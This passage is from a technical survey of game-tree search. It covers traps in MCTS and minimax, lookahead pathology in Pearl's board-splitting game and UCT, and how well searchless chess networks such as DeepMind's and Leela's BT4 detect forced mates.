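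| Game | Minimax in playouts | Minimax in selection | Minimax in backing up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch the Lion | 94.8% | 76.8% | 73.1% |
| Breakthrough | weaker than the original | 67.3% | 60.6% |
| Connect-4 | 72.1% | 53.6% | 49.9% |
| Othello | 43.7% | 50.8% | 49.2% |

In the last two columns, the gains follow trap density exactly, and the results close to 50% show no significant difference. This is good evidence that MCTS was losing games because it missed traps. Breakthrough breaks the pattern in the first column because searching during playouts takes too much computation. It has about 15 legal moves per position, against 6 to 9 in the other games, and even a one-ply search at each playout move cut the speed to about 16% of normal. With equal numbers of trials instead of equal time, that version won 67.6% of its games.

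In *MCTS-Minimax Hybrids with State Evaluations*, Baier and Winands (2018) then let the small searches use an evaluation formula. The strongest hybrid ran a minimax search after a set number of visits to a state and stored the result as imaginary trials. For example, a value of 0.6 with a weight of 100 counts as 60 wins in 100 trials. A refutation found by the small search then affects selection almost at once, without having to outweigh a long record of misleading results. In Breakthrough, this hybrid also beat a well-tuned standalone minimax program.

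### Learned evaluation after 2017

AlphaZero's success in chess showed that MCTS can cope with a game full of traps if a trained network guides it. Baier and Winands wrote that networks trained this way seemed to avoid traps "surprisingly well on their own", but still argued that MCTS is more prone to traps than alpha-beta search, whichever evaluation it uses. They ran no experiments with neural networks.

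The network can help in two ways. Its value estimate may reflect the danger to a king several plies before checkmate, so the reply that begins the refutation scores differently from the other 29. Its policy can also give that reply a high probability, so the search tries it often from the start.

A learned policy can steer the search away from a refutation by assigning it a low probability. Under AlphaZero's selection rule, after 800 trials from a state, an untried move with a probability of 0.001 has an exploration term of about 0.028c, where c is the exploration coefficient. A move with a probability of 0.3 has the same exploration term after 300 visits. The search may therefore never try the refutation, whereas a full-width minimax search would have to examine it.

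Learned values can also inherit the averaging problem from their training data. A network trained on game results estimates the average outcome for the players who produced them. Suppose the opponent has a forced win in some position but finds it in only a tenth of the training games, and the player averages +0.1 in the rest. The correct training target is −0.01. That value is an accurate prediction for those players, but a player who relies on it against a stronger opponent will fall into the trap.

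Average playout results are more informative when the players are stronger. In one typical grandmaster position, Ramanujan and colleagues ranked the legal moves using playouts between two players who each searched two plies ahead. This ranking closely matched that of an eight-ply search, while the ranking from random playouts matched it much less well. In the position where a two-ply search recommends moving the king into a soft trap, playouts between two-ply players led to the correct pawn move instead.

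Lookahead doesn't always improve playouts, however. Baier and Winands found that one-ply lookahead in playouts made their Connect-4 program worse, and it won only 36.3% of games even with equal numbers of trials. They illustrate a possible reason with a won position in which only one of four moves is safe. Random playouts from this position end in a win 75% of the time, because the opponent often misses the chance that a wrong move offers. With one-ply lookahead, the opponent always takes that chance but the player still can't foresee it, so the win rate drops to 25%. An average can therefore mislead in either direction, depending on which side's mistakes the training games contain.

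AlphaZero's training is less exposed to this problem than learning from weak games would be, because both sides search and the opponent finds many shallow refutations. But the same network guides both searches, so if it gives a refutation almost no probability, neither side is likely to play it, and the loss may never appear in the game results.

Ruoss and colleagues' chess networks learned from Stockfish's scores instead. Stockfish uses minimax, so its scores don't average over the opponent's replies, and a shallow trap should score close to a loss. The network can still average across positions. If it can't distinguish 30 positions, one lost and the other 29 worth +0.1, its best single estimate for all of them is again +0.06.

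## When looking ahead makes decisions worse

Minimax finds traps that UCT misses, but on some game trees it plays worse the deeper it searches, even if the extra search takes no time off its clock. Researchers call this lookahead pathology.

Search is pathological when a larger budget leads to worse decisions. Nguyen and Ramanujan explain that, in a pathological case, UCT might choose well with a tree of 100 positions and worse with one of 10,000. UCT often failed to recognise level-7 traps even with large budgets, but this does not by itself show pathology, because nothing suggests that it would have done better with small ones. To detect pathology, researchers have to compare the same program at several budgets.

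Studies of lookahead also have to count correct moves, because less accurate values don't always lead to worse moves. *Error Minimizing Minimax* (Wilson, Parker and Nau, 2009) describes an experiment on the chess ending of king and rook against king, in which deeper search could make the values less accurate and still improve the choice of move. The errors shifted the values of all the moves in a similar direction, so the moves stayed in the same order.

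### Pearl's board-splitting game

The standard example of pathology is a game that the computer scientist Judea Pearl invented to study the efficiency of search. Each square of the starting board contains a 1 with probability p and a 0 otherwise. The first player cuts the board in half vertically and throws one half away. The second player does the same to the remaining half, but cuts horizontally. They take turns until one square is left. If it contains a 1, the player who moved last wins, and otherwise the opponent does. In a more general version, each player cuts the board into b pieces and keeps one.

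Nau (1982), in *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games*, set p to about 0.38 for two-way cuts, because on a large board any other value makes one player almost certain to win. The obvious estimate of a board's value is the number of 1s left on it, which is sensible because the player who moves last is more likely to have a forced win when there are more 1s. But chance fills each square independently, so knowing the true value of one half of the board doesn't help predict the true value of the other.

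### How minimax amplifies errors

Wilson and colleagues analyse a simple value estimate that labels each position a win or a loss and is wrong with probability e, independently of its other mistakes. In an example with e = 0.1, player 1 has two moves. Move B wins whatever player 2 replies, while move C loses, but only to one of player 2's two replies.

A one-ply comparison judges the positions after B and C directly, and each judgement has a 10% chance of being wrong. A two-ply minimax search judges the four positions after player 2's replies:

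- It undervalues B if it mistakes either of the two winning positions for a loss, which has a probability of 1 − 0.9², or 19%.
- It overvalues C if it misses the refutation and also correctly sees that the other reply is harmless, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.9, or 9%.

If the program breaks ties at random, its chance of playing the wrong move is the average of these two error rates, which is 14% for the two-ply search and 10% for the one-ply comparison. The deeper search also makes the estimated value of the starting position less accurate. It wrongly scores the position as a loss when it undervalues B and evaluates C correctly, which happens 17.29% of the time.

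Move B causes the damage because it leads to a position where every option loses for player 2. The search gets that position wrong if it misjudges any one of those options. Wilson and colleagues show that with two moves per position, positions of this kind increase the error and all others reduce it. Every interesting game contains such positions, because without them one side could never lose.

Whether the harm outweighs the benefit depends on how unforgiving the game is. If both of player 2's replies refuted C, the search would overvalue C only 1% of the time, and the average error would be 10%, the same as without the second ply. The table continues the calculation for a forgiving tree, where no move after the first can throw away a win (a critical rate ρ of 0), and an unforgiving tree, where every winning position has exactly one winning move (ρ = 1).

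| Plies searched | Correct moves, forgiving tree | Correct moves, unforgiving tree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 90% | 86% |
| 3 | 97% | 83% |
| 4 | 96% | 77% |
| 5 | 99.7% | 73% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 53% |

When both trees have the same leaf errors, deeper search makes the program almost perfect in one and little better than a coin toss in the other. Pearl's game is closer to the second tree. With two-way cuts and p at 0.38, about 24% of winning positions have two winning moves and the other 76% have only one, so the critical rate is about 0.76.

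### The results of Beal and Nau

Donald Beal and Dana Nau independently discovered the problem around 1980. Beal modelled a program that mistakes wins for losses at a fixed rate, hoping to show that backing values up the tree reduces the error. Sadikov, Bratko and Kononenko recount that it increased the error instead, and that Beal called the result "disappointing".

Nau proved a more general result in *Pathology on Game Trees* (1980). In his trees, each position where the choice matters has m correct moves and n wrong ones. For almost every value estimate of the kind he considered, and for all but finitely many combinations of m and n, the chance of a correct move tends to m/(m + n), the success rate of a random choice, as the search gets deeper. The unforgiving tree in the table is the case m = n = 1, and its accuracy falls towards 50%. This happens because minimax becomes increasingly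 likely to give every move the same value, so the program has to pick at random. The theorem assumes that the search never reaches the end of the game.

Nau then found pathology in 1982 in Pearl's game, using the natural count of 1s to evaluate positions. In positions with 15 moves left and a choice between one winning and one losing move, a one-ply search chose correctly 58.8% of the time. Accuracy fell to 55.5% at seven plies and 50.1% at thirteen. It rose to 100% at fourteen plies because the count is exact when only one move remains.

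Deeper searches made worse decisions even though they evaluated positions nearer the end of the game, where the estimate is more accurate. With four moves left, a one-ply search is right 90% of the time. Better leaf evaluations alone therefore aren't enough to make search improve decisions.

### Why most games escape

In chess and checkers, by contrast, deeper search had reliably produced stronger programs. Nau attributed the difference to local similarity, the extent to which states close to one another in the tree have similar true values. A chess player who is a rook ahead is still a rook ahead after most moves, but in Pearl's game two moves from the same position can lead to halves of the board with nothing in common.

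To test this, Nau kept the rules and the value estimate but changed how the board was filled. Each branch of the game tree received +1 or −1 at random, and a square contained a 1 if the numbers on the path to it had a positive sum. Neighbouring squares share most of their path, so they tend to match. With 14 moves left, accuracy now rose from 87.7% when searching one ply ahead to 98.1% when searching twelve. Beal, and separately Bratko and Gams, also concluded in 1982 that clusters of similar values prevent this problem in real games.

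Looking ahead does more harm when each position offers more moves and neighbouring positions have little similarity. Nau (1983) simulated 3,200 games for each setting in *Pathology on Game Trees Revisited, and an Alternative to Minimaxing*. With six moves left in Pearl's game, searching four plies instead of one raised accuracy from 80.9% to 83.3% when players cut the board in two, but lowered it from 61.9% to 56.5% when they cut it in six. In the version with similar neighbours, the same extra search with six-way cuts raised accuracy from 98.5% to 99.9%.

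A second protection is granularity, the number of distinct values an estimate can return. Luštrek explains in *Pathology in heuristic search* that minimax discards the extreme values at each level. If there were only a few values to begin with, soon only two remain, and the search behaves like Beal's win-or-loss model. According to Wilson and colleagues, later work found that the number of values a program needs grows exponentially with the branching factor when sibling positions are unrelated, but stays low when they are similar. Chess programs typically use thousands of values.

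Luštrek, Gams and Bratko (2005), in *Why Minimax Works*, thought the models treated errors unrealistically, since Beal's program was as likely to misjudge a hopeless position as an even one. They instead gave positions real-numbered values and added random noise with the same standard deviation to each. If that standard deviation is one pawn, an estimate gets the winner wrong about 42% of the time when one side is a fifth of a pawn ahead, but only about 2% of the time when it is two pawns ahead. Many moves after an even position, more of the possible positions are clearly won or lost, so estimates get the winner wrong less often as depth increases. This removed the pathology without any similarity between siblings beyond what the model already implied.

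Luštrek also explains why minimax can reduce noise. If the best move's estimate is too low, the estimate of another good move can take its place. When two moves' true values differ by one standard deviation of the noise, taking the higher estimate reduces the mean squared error by about 20%. But taking the maximum also favours moves whose estimates are too high by chance. With two equally good moves, these effects cancel exactly, and with ten equally good moves the mean squared error is about 2.7 times as large as for a single estimate. Most of that extra error is an upward bias, which does little harm if it affects all the moves at the root equally.

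A recent textbook, *Learning to Play* (2026), accepts that minimax can enlarge noise, but adds that the resulting pathology is infrequent in practice.

### Do early endings explain it?

Pearl thought local similarity could remove pathology but was too weak in real games to fully explain its absence. According to Nau's 1983 paper, Pearl's analysis that year found that, for a certain class of games, the error of the value estimate must fall by more than 50% with every ply to avoid pathology. In Pearl's game, the error from counting 1s falls far more slowly than this for most of the game. Between 15 and 14 moves from the end, for example, the one-ply error rate falls only from 41% to 40%.

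But the pathology disappeared when Pearl let some positions at every level of the tree end the game. He called these early endings traps. They aren't quite the same as level-k traps, where the opponent still has to play out a win, but a level-k trap leads to early endings by definition. A search that reaches an early ending replaces an estimate with an exact result. If Pearl is right, the sudden losses that make quick judgement dangerous are also a reason search works.

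Abramson (1985), in *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax*, tested a related idea with a game-playing program. Minimax was pathological when the program's value estimate could detect wins only at the bottom of the tree, but the pathology vanished when it could detect them at various levels. This supports Pearl's mechanism and extends it to wins that a program can identify before the game is over. A related abstract, *An Explanation of and Cure for Minimax Pathology*, notes that the share of positions that end the game has to exceed a threshold.

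How high is the threshold? In the unforgiving tree with b moves per position, a small error grows about b-fold where every move loses, because any one of b misjudgements is enough. It stays about the same where exactly one move wins. Two plies therefore multiply it by b. If a share t of positions has a known result, the factor becomes

b · (1 − t)²

and small errors shrink only if t is greater than 1 − 1/√b. That is 29% of positions for two moves and 82% for thirty.

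Chess can't come close to 82%. Even shallow traps are present in only a small minority of grandmaster positions, and positions that end the game must be rarer still. So early endings alone probably can't keep lookahead from making decisions worse in the unforgiving parts of chess. They may not have to, because extra winning moves lower the threshold, and evaluations with realistic errors and many distinct values also help. Pearl's argument correctly explains why exact results improve search, but it is doubtful as the main reason chess programs benefit from depth.

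### Pathology in real games and on maps

*When is it better not to look ahead?* (Nau, Luštrek and colleagues, 2010) brought the competing explanations together, using simulations and experiments on existing games. In Nguyen and Ramanujan's summary of the result, pathology is strongest when the branching factor is high, local similarity is low and the value estimate has few distinct values.

Nau and colleagues studied two chess endgames, a modified version of kalah (a form of Mancala), and the 8-puzzle, in which one player slides numbered tiles into order. They found pathological situations, where searching deeper leads to worse decisions, in all three games and concluded that the phenomenon is "more common than has been thought". A program can gain from deeper search over a whole game and still play worse because of it in particular positions, so the finding doesn't mean that deeper search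 usually hurts in chess endgames.

The 8-puzzle shows that pathology doesn't require an opponent. Luštrek and Bulitko, in *Thinking Too Much*, looked for it in pathfinding on five maps from a commercial computer game. Their program searched a set number of steps ahead, moved to the most promising square at the edge of the searched area, and searched again. They tried depths from 1 to 10 on each of 1,000 problems. In over 90% of the problems, at least one increase in depth produced a longer route.

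This criterion is lenient, since any one of nine comparisons could trigger it. In tests of single decisions across the maps, only 3.9% of states were pathological. Much of the difference arose because the program updated its distance estimates as it travelled, which helped shallow searches more, and because it searched less often when it looked further ahead. Making it search after every move reduced the share of problems where looking further ahead lengthened the route from about 93% to 40%.

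Luštrek and Bulitko suggest a more general reason why lookahead can make decisions worse. A planner picks the square with the lowest estimated distance to the goal. If all the estimates are too low, the lowest one is likely to be especially wrong, and a wider search gives the planner more chances to find such an error.

### Pathology in UCT

Early work on pathology in games concentrated on minimax. Nguyen and Ramanujan tested whether it also occurs in UCT, using their critical win-loss games, in which ρ sets how many moves turn a win into a loss. They generated 500 games for each combination of settings, ran UCT with budgets from 10 to 100,000 trials, and divided its accuracy at each budget by its accuracy at 10 trials. A ratio below 1 means that the extra search made decisions less accurate.

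At ρ = 1, UCT was pathological whatever the branching factor, exploration constant or source of the value estimates. At ρ = 0.9, the pathology was clearest with many moves per position and a lot of exploration. At ρ = 0.5, it almost disappeared. The result at ρ = 1 also held in games up to 2,000 plies long and with estimates modelled on an Othello program instead of Stockfish, with minor exceptions.

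They also proved that deeper search can make UCT's decisions worse even when every leaf evaluation is correct. With perfect values, a one-ply comparison always chooses correctly, so further search cannot improve the choice. Minimax would still choose correctly, but UCT averages values, and with ρ = 1 and an impractically high exploration constant, its choice becomes random.

In experiments with error-free value estimates, pathology also appeared at less extreme exploration constants, but only when they were still high. Errors in the estimates therefore probably contribute to the pathology UCT shows at lower constants.

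Minimax showed a similar pattern in the same games, with the strongest pathology at ρ of 0.7 and above. This occurred even though the value estimates were finely graded, which should have offered some protection according to the 2010 account. Nguyen and Ramanujan suggest that how researchers model errors may matter as well as the number of values.

In Nguyen and Ramanujan's games, each estimate depends only on whether the position is won or lost, so a position close to defeat is as easy to misjudge as one at the start. The main experiments also used games 50 plies long so that searches would rarely reach an ending. These choices remove two protections against pathology that real games have, so the results show that high critical rates can cause pathology, but not that chess programs suffer from it wherever most moves are bad. UCT showed little pathology in Pearl's game, although Nguyen and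 Ramanujan could only test small boards.

They recommend plotting decision quality against search budget before deploying UCT in a new setting. This is an easy precaution, but it requires a way to tell which decisions are correct. An average over many positions can also hide a minority in which more search makes decisions worse.

### Is a quick judgement safer?

Pearl's game is weak evidence that a program should trust its first judgement instead of looking ahead. Deep search did make decisions worse in that game, but the first judgement was only slightly better than guessing. With 15 moves left, the one-ply comparison was right 58.8% of the time, when guessing would have been right 50% of the time. In the version with similar neighbours, where search helped, the same estimate was right 87.7% of the time with 14 moves left.

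The connection probably holds more widely. Amos noted that amortised estimates work best where the right answer changes smoothly. In most board games, one move changes only a small part of the board, so neighbouring positions in the game tree look alike to the network. If their true values are unrelated, the network can infer little about a position's value from a training position one move away. Low local similarity therefore makes the network's estimates less accurate before it harms the search.

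Nim is full of traps, since a single move often turns a won position into a lost one, but a network that had learned the exact formula for winning would need no lookahead. The network would have to discover that formula, because averaging over similar-looking positions would fail.

Artificial experiments can hide this connection. In the table above, the value estimate is right 90% of the time in both trees because the calculation assumes it. Nguyen and Ramanujan likewise drew their estimates from the same distributions regardless of the critical rate. A real network would probably be less accurate in the unforgiving games, so these comparisons overstate how well the player who doesn't search would do.

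Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that an evaluation which misjudges a position will often misjudge the positions that follow. If a network makes the same mistake at every leaf below a move, minimax passes the mistake up unchanged, so searching makes the decision neither better nor worse.

Where estimates are good and values change gradually, even a little search can improve decisions. *PureTD* (2026) trained a backgammon network to play without search, then measured how much lookahead helped. The network's error score, based on analysis by a stronger program, fell from 0.80 with no search to 0.40 with one ply and 0.29 with two.

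A program can also choose at each position between its quick judgement and its search. Wilson and colleagues built a version of minimax that tracks the probability of error at each point in the tree and keeps the direct estimate wherever deeper search would be less reliable. In the two-ply example, it reduces the chance of misjudging the starting position from 17.29% to 9.1%. It showed no pathology in their experiments on Pearl's game and the version with similar neighbours. But the method requires the error rate of its estimates and assumes that errors are independent, and Wilson and colleagues found no obvious way to combine it with alpha-beta pruning.

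All of this concerns lookahead that ends in estimates; lookahead that reaches certain outcomes is different, as the jump from 50.1% to 100% in Pearl's game shows. If a search proves that the opponent can force a win after a move, that move loses, however inaccurate the estimates elsewhere in the tree are. The proof requires correct rules and a winning reply to every defence, and finding no forced loss within k plies doesn't rule out longer ones. Within those limits, checking for shallow traps can't cause pathology. A program can reject the moves that provably lose and still use its direct estimate to rank the rest. The first small minimax searches that Baier and Winands added to MCTS were of this kind.

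## How far chess networks see without search

A player without search never checks its moves for forced losses, so its network has to recognise the danger on its own. Chess is well suited to measuring how well networks do this, because researchers can check the answers with strong engines and run the same network with and without search.

### The 2024 DeepMind study

Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a large test of this kind in 2024. Their biggest network has 270 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It predicts Stockfish's score for each legal move, and the program plays the move with the highest predicted score.

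The network solved 95.4% of 10,000 Lichess puzzles, where a puzzle counted as solved only if the network found every move of the solution. Memorisation can't explain this result, because only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions appeared in the training data.

In fast games on Lichess, the network earned a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 against humans but only 2299 against bots. Part of the gap may arise because people on Lichess rarely play bots, so the two groups' ratings may not be comparable. People also tend to resign lost positions, whereas bots play on, and the network sometimes fails to finish a won game. Bots may also exploit tactical mistakes that people overlook.

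Strong players who reviewed the games found evidence for this last explanation. In most of the losses to bots, a single tactical blunder decided the game. In one game, the network captured a pawn with its bishop and lost the bishop after a simple pawn move in reply. The review was informal, so it can't show how much of the 596-point gap comes from blunders.

Ratings for Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, also vary between settings. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, mention a bot that used only Leela's policy and reached ratings above 2600 on Lichess. Ruoss and colleagues measured a rating of 2224 for another version of Leela's policy, which played mostly against bots. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, avoid calling such networks grandmasters, partly because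 nobody has tested them in slow games.

### The same networks with and without search

Ruoss and colleagues also held a tournament among their networks, Stockfish, and several versions of AlphaZero and Leela. In the table, "policy" means playing the policy's most probable move, and "values" means running the value estimate on the position after each legal move.

| Player | Puzzles solved | Tournament rating |
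|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, policy | 56.1% | 1777 |
| AlphaZero, values | 82.0% | 1992 |
| AlphaZero, 400 trials of MCTS | 95.6% | 2470 |
| Leela, policy | 88.6% | 2292 |
| Leela, values | 95.9% | 2418 |
| Leela, 400 trials of MCTS | 99.6% | 2858 |
| DeepMind's 270-million-parameter network | 95.4% | 2299 |
| Stockfish, 50 milliseconds per legal move | 99.8% | 2711 |

Leela's policy failed on about one puzzle in nine. With 400 trials of search, the program failed on one in 250.

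Comparing the values of the positions after each possible move eliminated nearly two-thirds of the policy's failures. Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, found almost the same reduction with a newer network trained on Leela's games. It solved 93.5% of the puzzles when choosing moves by policy and 97.6% when choosing by value, though its rating rose only from 2347 to 2385. Choosing by value needs about 20 network passes per move instead of one, but it lets the network evaluate the position that a move produces.

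The table also shows that Leela's policy failed on more than twice as many puzzles as DeepMind's network, although their ratings are only seven points apart, so a rating is a poor guide to how often a player misses a tactic. The comparison can't identify the cause of the difference, because the two programs differ in both training and the information they receive.

Training a network on better Stockfish scores doesn't necessarily help. When Ruoss and colleagues gave Stockfish ten times as long to compute the scores for a small network, the network's puzzle accuracy was 83.3%, about the same as the 84.0% it reached with the original scores. At that size, the limit was probably the network or the amount of data.

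Unfamiliar positions reduce playing strength more. Another of their small networks was rated 2054 in ordinary chess but only 1539 in Fischer random chess, where the pieces move the same way but the back row is shuffled at the start.

### Playing without a plan

A program that searches can find a winning line and follow it. DeepMind's network chooses each move from scratch, with no record of any earlier plan, and this causes two kinds of failure.

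A chess game can end in a draw if the same position occurs three times, but the network built by Ruoss and colleagues receives only the current position, so it can't tell whether that position has occurred before. They added a check that scores a move as a draw if it would immediately trigger the rule. This doesn't stop an opponent from steering the game towards a repetition several moves later.

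The other failure is putting off checkmate in won positions. The researchers scored every forced mate as 100%, so the network never learned to prefer a mate in three to a mate in five. In one game against a human, their smallest network had both available and chose the longer one. That move still won, but the network could switch to a different winning plan on each later turn. Every extra move was another chance to make a mistake, and the network sometimes drew or even lost games it should have won.

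To prevent this, when the top five moves all score above 99%, the program plays the one Stockfish ranks highest. Stockfish uses search, so the player described as searchless gets help from search in clearly won positions.

Neither failure proves that a network needs search. Giving it the history of the game would let it recognise repetitions. A network can also learn to distinguish a quick win from a slow one. Sadmine and colleagues describe an output that Leela's developers added to predict how many plies remain in the game.

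### Accuracy by length of the forced mate

Puzzle scores mix short tactics with long ones. Miłosz and colleagues separated them by testing BT4, Leela's strongest released network, on forced mates of different lengths. BT4 is a transformer with 191 million parameters. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes how this design treats each of the 64 squares as a separate input and adjusts the connections between squares to suit the position. It added more than 100 rating points to Leela's full program.

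BT4 learned its policy by imitating the share of visits an AlphaZero-style search gave each move. In the test, it played the policy's top move after a single network pass. The test used 20,000 Lichess positions for each mate length from one to four moves, and 4,465 with mate in five. BT4 passed a position only if every move it played kept the forced mate. If several moves did so, any of them counted.

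| Forced mate | Plies to mate | Solved | Estimated accuracy on the first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| In 1 move | 1 | 99.94% | 99.9% |
| In 2 moves | 3 | 98.8% | 98.9% |
| In 3 moves | 5 | 92.6% | 93.7% |
| In 4 moves | 7 | 77.2% | 83.3% |
| In 5 moves | 9 | 58.0% | 75.2% |

Some decline is inevitable, because a mate in five requires five correct moves. But if each move were as easy as a mate in one, the network would still solve 99.7% of the mates in five.

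The last column estimates how much harder the first move becomes as mates get longer. After a correct first move, a mate in five becomes a mate in four. If that remaining mate is as hard as a typical mate-in-four puzzle, first-move accuracy is 58.0% divided by 77.2%, or about 75%. These figures are approximate, because mates that arise within longer puzzles may be easier or harder than average. The network seems to miss the first move of a mate in five about a quarter of the time, compared with about 1% for a mate in two.

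A single pass through the network evidently replaces a lot of search. With 30 legal moves at each turn, there are about 22 billion lines of seven plies, yet the network solved more than three-quarters of the mates of that length. The number of lines exaggerates the difficulty, because a good search would skip most of them, but the result is still impressive for a program that tries out no moves.

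For a player facing traps, the decline matters more than the high starting point. A full-width minimax search of nine plies finds every mate in five, while the network misses about 42% of them. The network's errors are concentrated in long forced lines, where a searching opponent has the greatest advantage.

The network failed on about 12 of the 20,000 positions with a mate in one. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) examines a failure of this kind in the same network. The network gave a pawn capture a probability of 35.8% and the queen move that gives checkmate 28.8%, apparently because it put too much weight on defence. Trying each legal move and applying the rules would have revealed the checkmate without any value estimate.

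### Fine-tuning on self-play and on puzzles

Imitating a search differs slightly from choosing the best move for a player who will continue without searching. Miłosz and colleagues therefore trained BT4 further by having it play against itself, with one network pass per move, for 2,000 training steps and about two million moves.

After each move, the training rule made that move more likely if the expected result had improved. Except at the end of a game, the expected result came from the network's own value estimate, so if the estimate missed a trap, there was no immediate signal that the move into it was bad.

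Training penalized the network for dropping moves that the original policy rated as promising. Without any such restraint, its opening play narrowed until one line had 99.9% of the probability. For comparison, the researchers replaced the penalty with the standard bonus for varied moves, which treats all legal moves as equally worth trying.

They also trained a control version for the same number of steps, using only puzzle solutions and excluding the test puzzles. The table shows the results on 100,000 ordinary puzzles and 20,000 hard ones, and the change in playing strength without search.

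| Further training | Ordinary puzzles | Hard puzzles | Rating change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.9% | 60.0% | 0 |
| Self-play with the penalty | 94.9% | 62.7% | +12 |
| Self-play with the variety bonus | 94.9% | 62.3% | −6 |
| Puzzle solutions only | 96.8% | 68.0% | −258 |

Self-play with the penalty also raised accuracy on mates in four from 77% to about 81%. The rating gain is small, with a margin of error of about 8 points, and each version comes from a single training run.

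Most of the improvement came from puzzles the original network had nearly solved. When it chose a wrong move, the right one was its second choice 71% of the time. Self-play fixed many of these cases, but none of the 390 in which the original policy gave the right move a probability below 5%. This fits a finding in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) that a Leela network can rank a winning move first in its middle layers but not in its last one.

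The puzzle-trained control solved the most puzzles but was by far the weakest player. Against the original network, it won 169 games, drew 101 and lost 730. Miłosz and colleagues blame its weak play on the mismatch between the puzzles and the positions the network reaches in its own games. Part of the mismatch is probably that every puzzle contains a winning move, so a network trained only on puzzles never sees the many quiet positions where a tempting sacrifice loses a piece. The experiment didn't test this explanation.

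Average strength and tactical accuracy are therefore separate abilities, and training can improve one while damaging the other. A rating depends on all the moves in a game, including the many that involve no tactics, whereas a puzzle score covers only positions that contain a winning tactic.

However, the control doesn't show that better trap detection makes a player weaker. Solving a puzzle means finding one's own win, and a network could get better at this while getting worse at avoiding the opponent's traps. The control may have lost so many games partly because it fell into more traps, but the study didn't count how often this happened.

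### Finding a win and avoiding a loss

A mate in five for the opponent is a level-9 trap. To avoid it, a policy network has to reject the losing move one ply before the opponent's winning line begins. That could make avoiding a trap harder than solving the corresponding puzzle. But the network only has to detect that the move is dangerous. It doesn't have to find all five of the opponent's moves, and general signs that the king is exposed may be enough.

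A player who misses a mate in five often still has a winning position, but allowing one loses the game if the opponent finds it. A network can therefore miss many long mates without its rating dropping much, as long as it rarely allows them.

Puzzle failures don't measure the blunder rate per move either. Puzzles are positions chosen because they have a forceful solution, and Lichess rates their difficulty by how often people solve them. Most moves in a real game are easier, but a player has to make many of them.

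Endgame tablebases allow a direct count of blunders. *On the Road to Perfection?* (Haque, Wei and Müller, 2021) used them to compare Leela's policy with its full search in three- and four-piece endings. Sadmine and colleagues extended the work to five pieces and tested the policy in about 12.4 million won positions and 6 million drawn ones. The policy gave up 1.32% of the wins and 1.07% of the draws.

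The error rate in drawn positions measures trap avoidance more closely than any puzzle score does, because each of those errors turned a safe position into a lost one. In four-piece endings, the rate ranged from 0.24% with a queen against a bishop to 4.6% with a queen against a rook. When Sadmine and colleagues retested four sets of positions with a search of up to 400 nodes, the number of mistakes fell sharply.

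These rates don't apply directly to real games. The positions come from all legal arrangements of the pieces, many of which wouldn't arise in a sensible game, and the count includes losses that an opponent might need a very long time to force. The network also dates from 2023 or earlier. Miłosz and colleagues didn't report a similar count for BT4, so we can't tell from its results on mates how often it moves into a forced loss.

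*Impartial Games* (2022) describes positions where Leela's policy ranked the wrong move first. In one, the policy gave 50.4% probability to a losing move, even though Leela's value estimate correctly favoured the winning move. Comparing values after each move would probably have prevented the mistake. In another, the policy guided the search so poorly that Leela examined more than a million nodes without finding a forced mate. An ordinary alpha-beta search would typically find that mate almost instantly.

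### Training a network to predict the line

Ye, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried to build lookahead into a network's training in *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion*. Their network, DiffuSearch, learns to predict the next move together with the positions and moves that should follow it. It starts with a sequence of blanks and fills them in over 20 rounds, so its predictions about later moves can influence its choice of the first. In the training lines, Stockfish chose the moves for both sides.

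All the networks were trained on positions from 100,000 games. DiffuSearch solved 58.5% of the puzzles. A network of the same kind that predicted only the next move solved 20.8%, and one that scored each legal move solved 24.3%. An MCTS player with 100 trials per move solved 20.7%.

Predicting the intermediate positions was essential to DiffuSearch's performance. In a smaller experiment, it matched Stockfish's choice of move 41.3% of the time when it predicted both positions and moves. When it predicted moves alone, it matched only 15.1% of the time, less often than a network that predicted just the next move (22.1%). Future moves are probably hard to predict without keeping track of where the pieces will be.

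The comparison with MCTS is less impressive than it looks because the networks had only about 7 million parameters and the value network that guided the search was much weaker than the policy. Search added almost nothing to the policy's strength, but added 566 rating points to Leela's. DeepMind's much larger network also solved far more puzzles than DiffuSearch without predicting any future positions. The experiment shows that these training targets can help a small network, but not that they can replace search in a strong program. DiffuSearch also runs its network 20 times per move, so it doesn't choose moves in a single pass.

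In *Learning to Plan via Supervised Contrastive Learning and Strategic Interpolation* (2025), Hamara, Rivas and colleagues kept a small amount of explicit search. Their network maps each position to a point in an abstract space where positions with similar evaluations lie close together. The program chooses moves that lead towards the winning region, using a six-ply beam search that follows only a few promising lines at each step. They estimate its rating at 2593.

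Both methods can still overlook a refutation. A beam search may discard the opponent's best reply because it looks unpromising at first. DiffuSearch predicts a reply without comparing it with the alternatives, so if it predicts a harmless one, no later step corrects the mistake.

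## Lookahead inside a network, and the habits that override it

A searchless program has no search tree, but its network may still look ahead internally. Leela's network passes a position through a series of layers before it outputs a move. Some layers could work out what follows a move, and later ones could use the result. It would then be wrong to describe the network as working without lookahead, even though the program is searchless.

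### Future moves in Leela's network

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* tested for lookahead in a Leela transformer that is older than BT4 and has 15 layers and 109 million parameters. The network keeps a list of numbers, called activations, for each of the 64 squares, and every layer updates them. Components called attention heads carry information between squares.

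Jenner and colleagues wanted positions that are hard to solve by recognising a familiar pattern. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, removed those a smaller Leela network could solve, and kept those the larger one solved, which left about 22,500. In one puzzle, White sacrifices a knight on g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. If the larger network looks ahead, its activations for h4 should affect whether it chooses the knight move.

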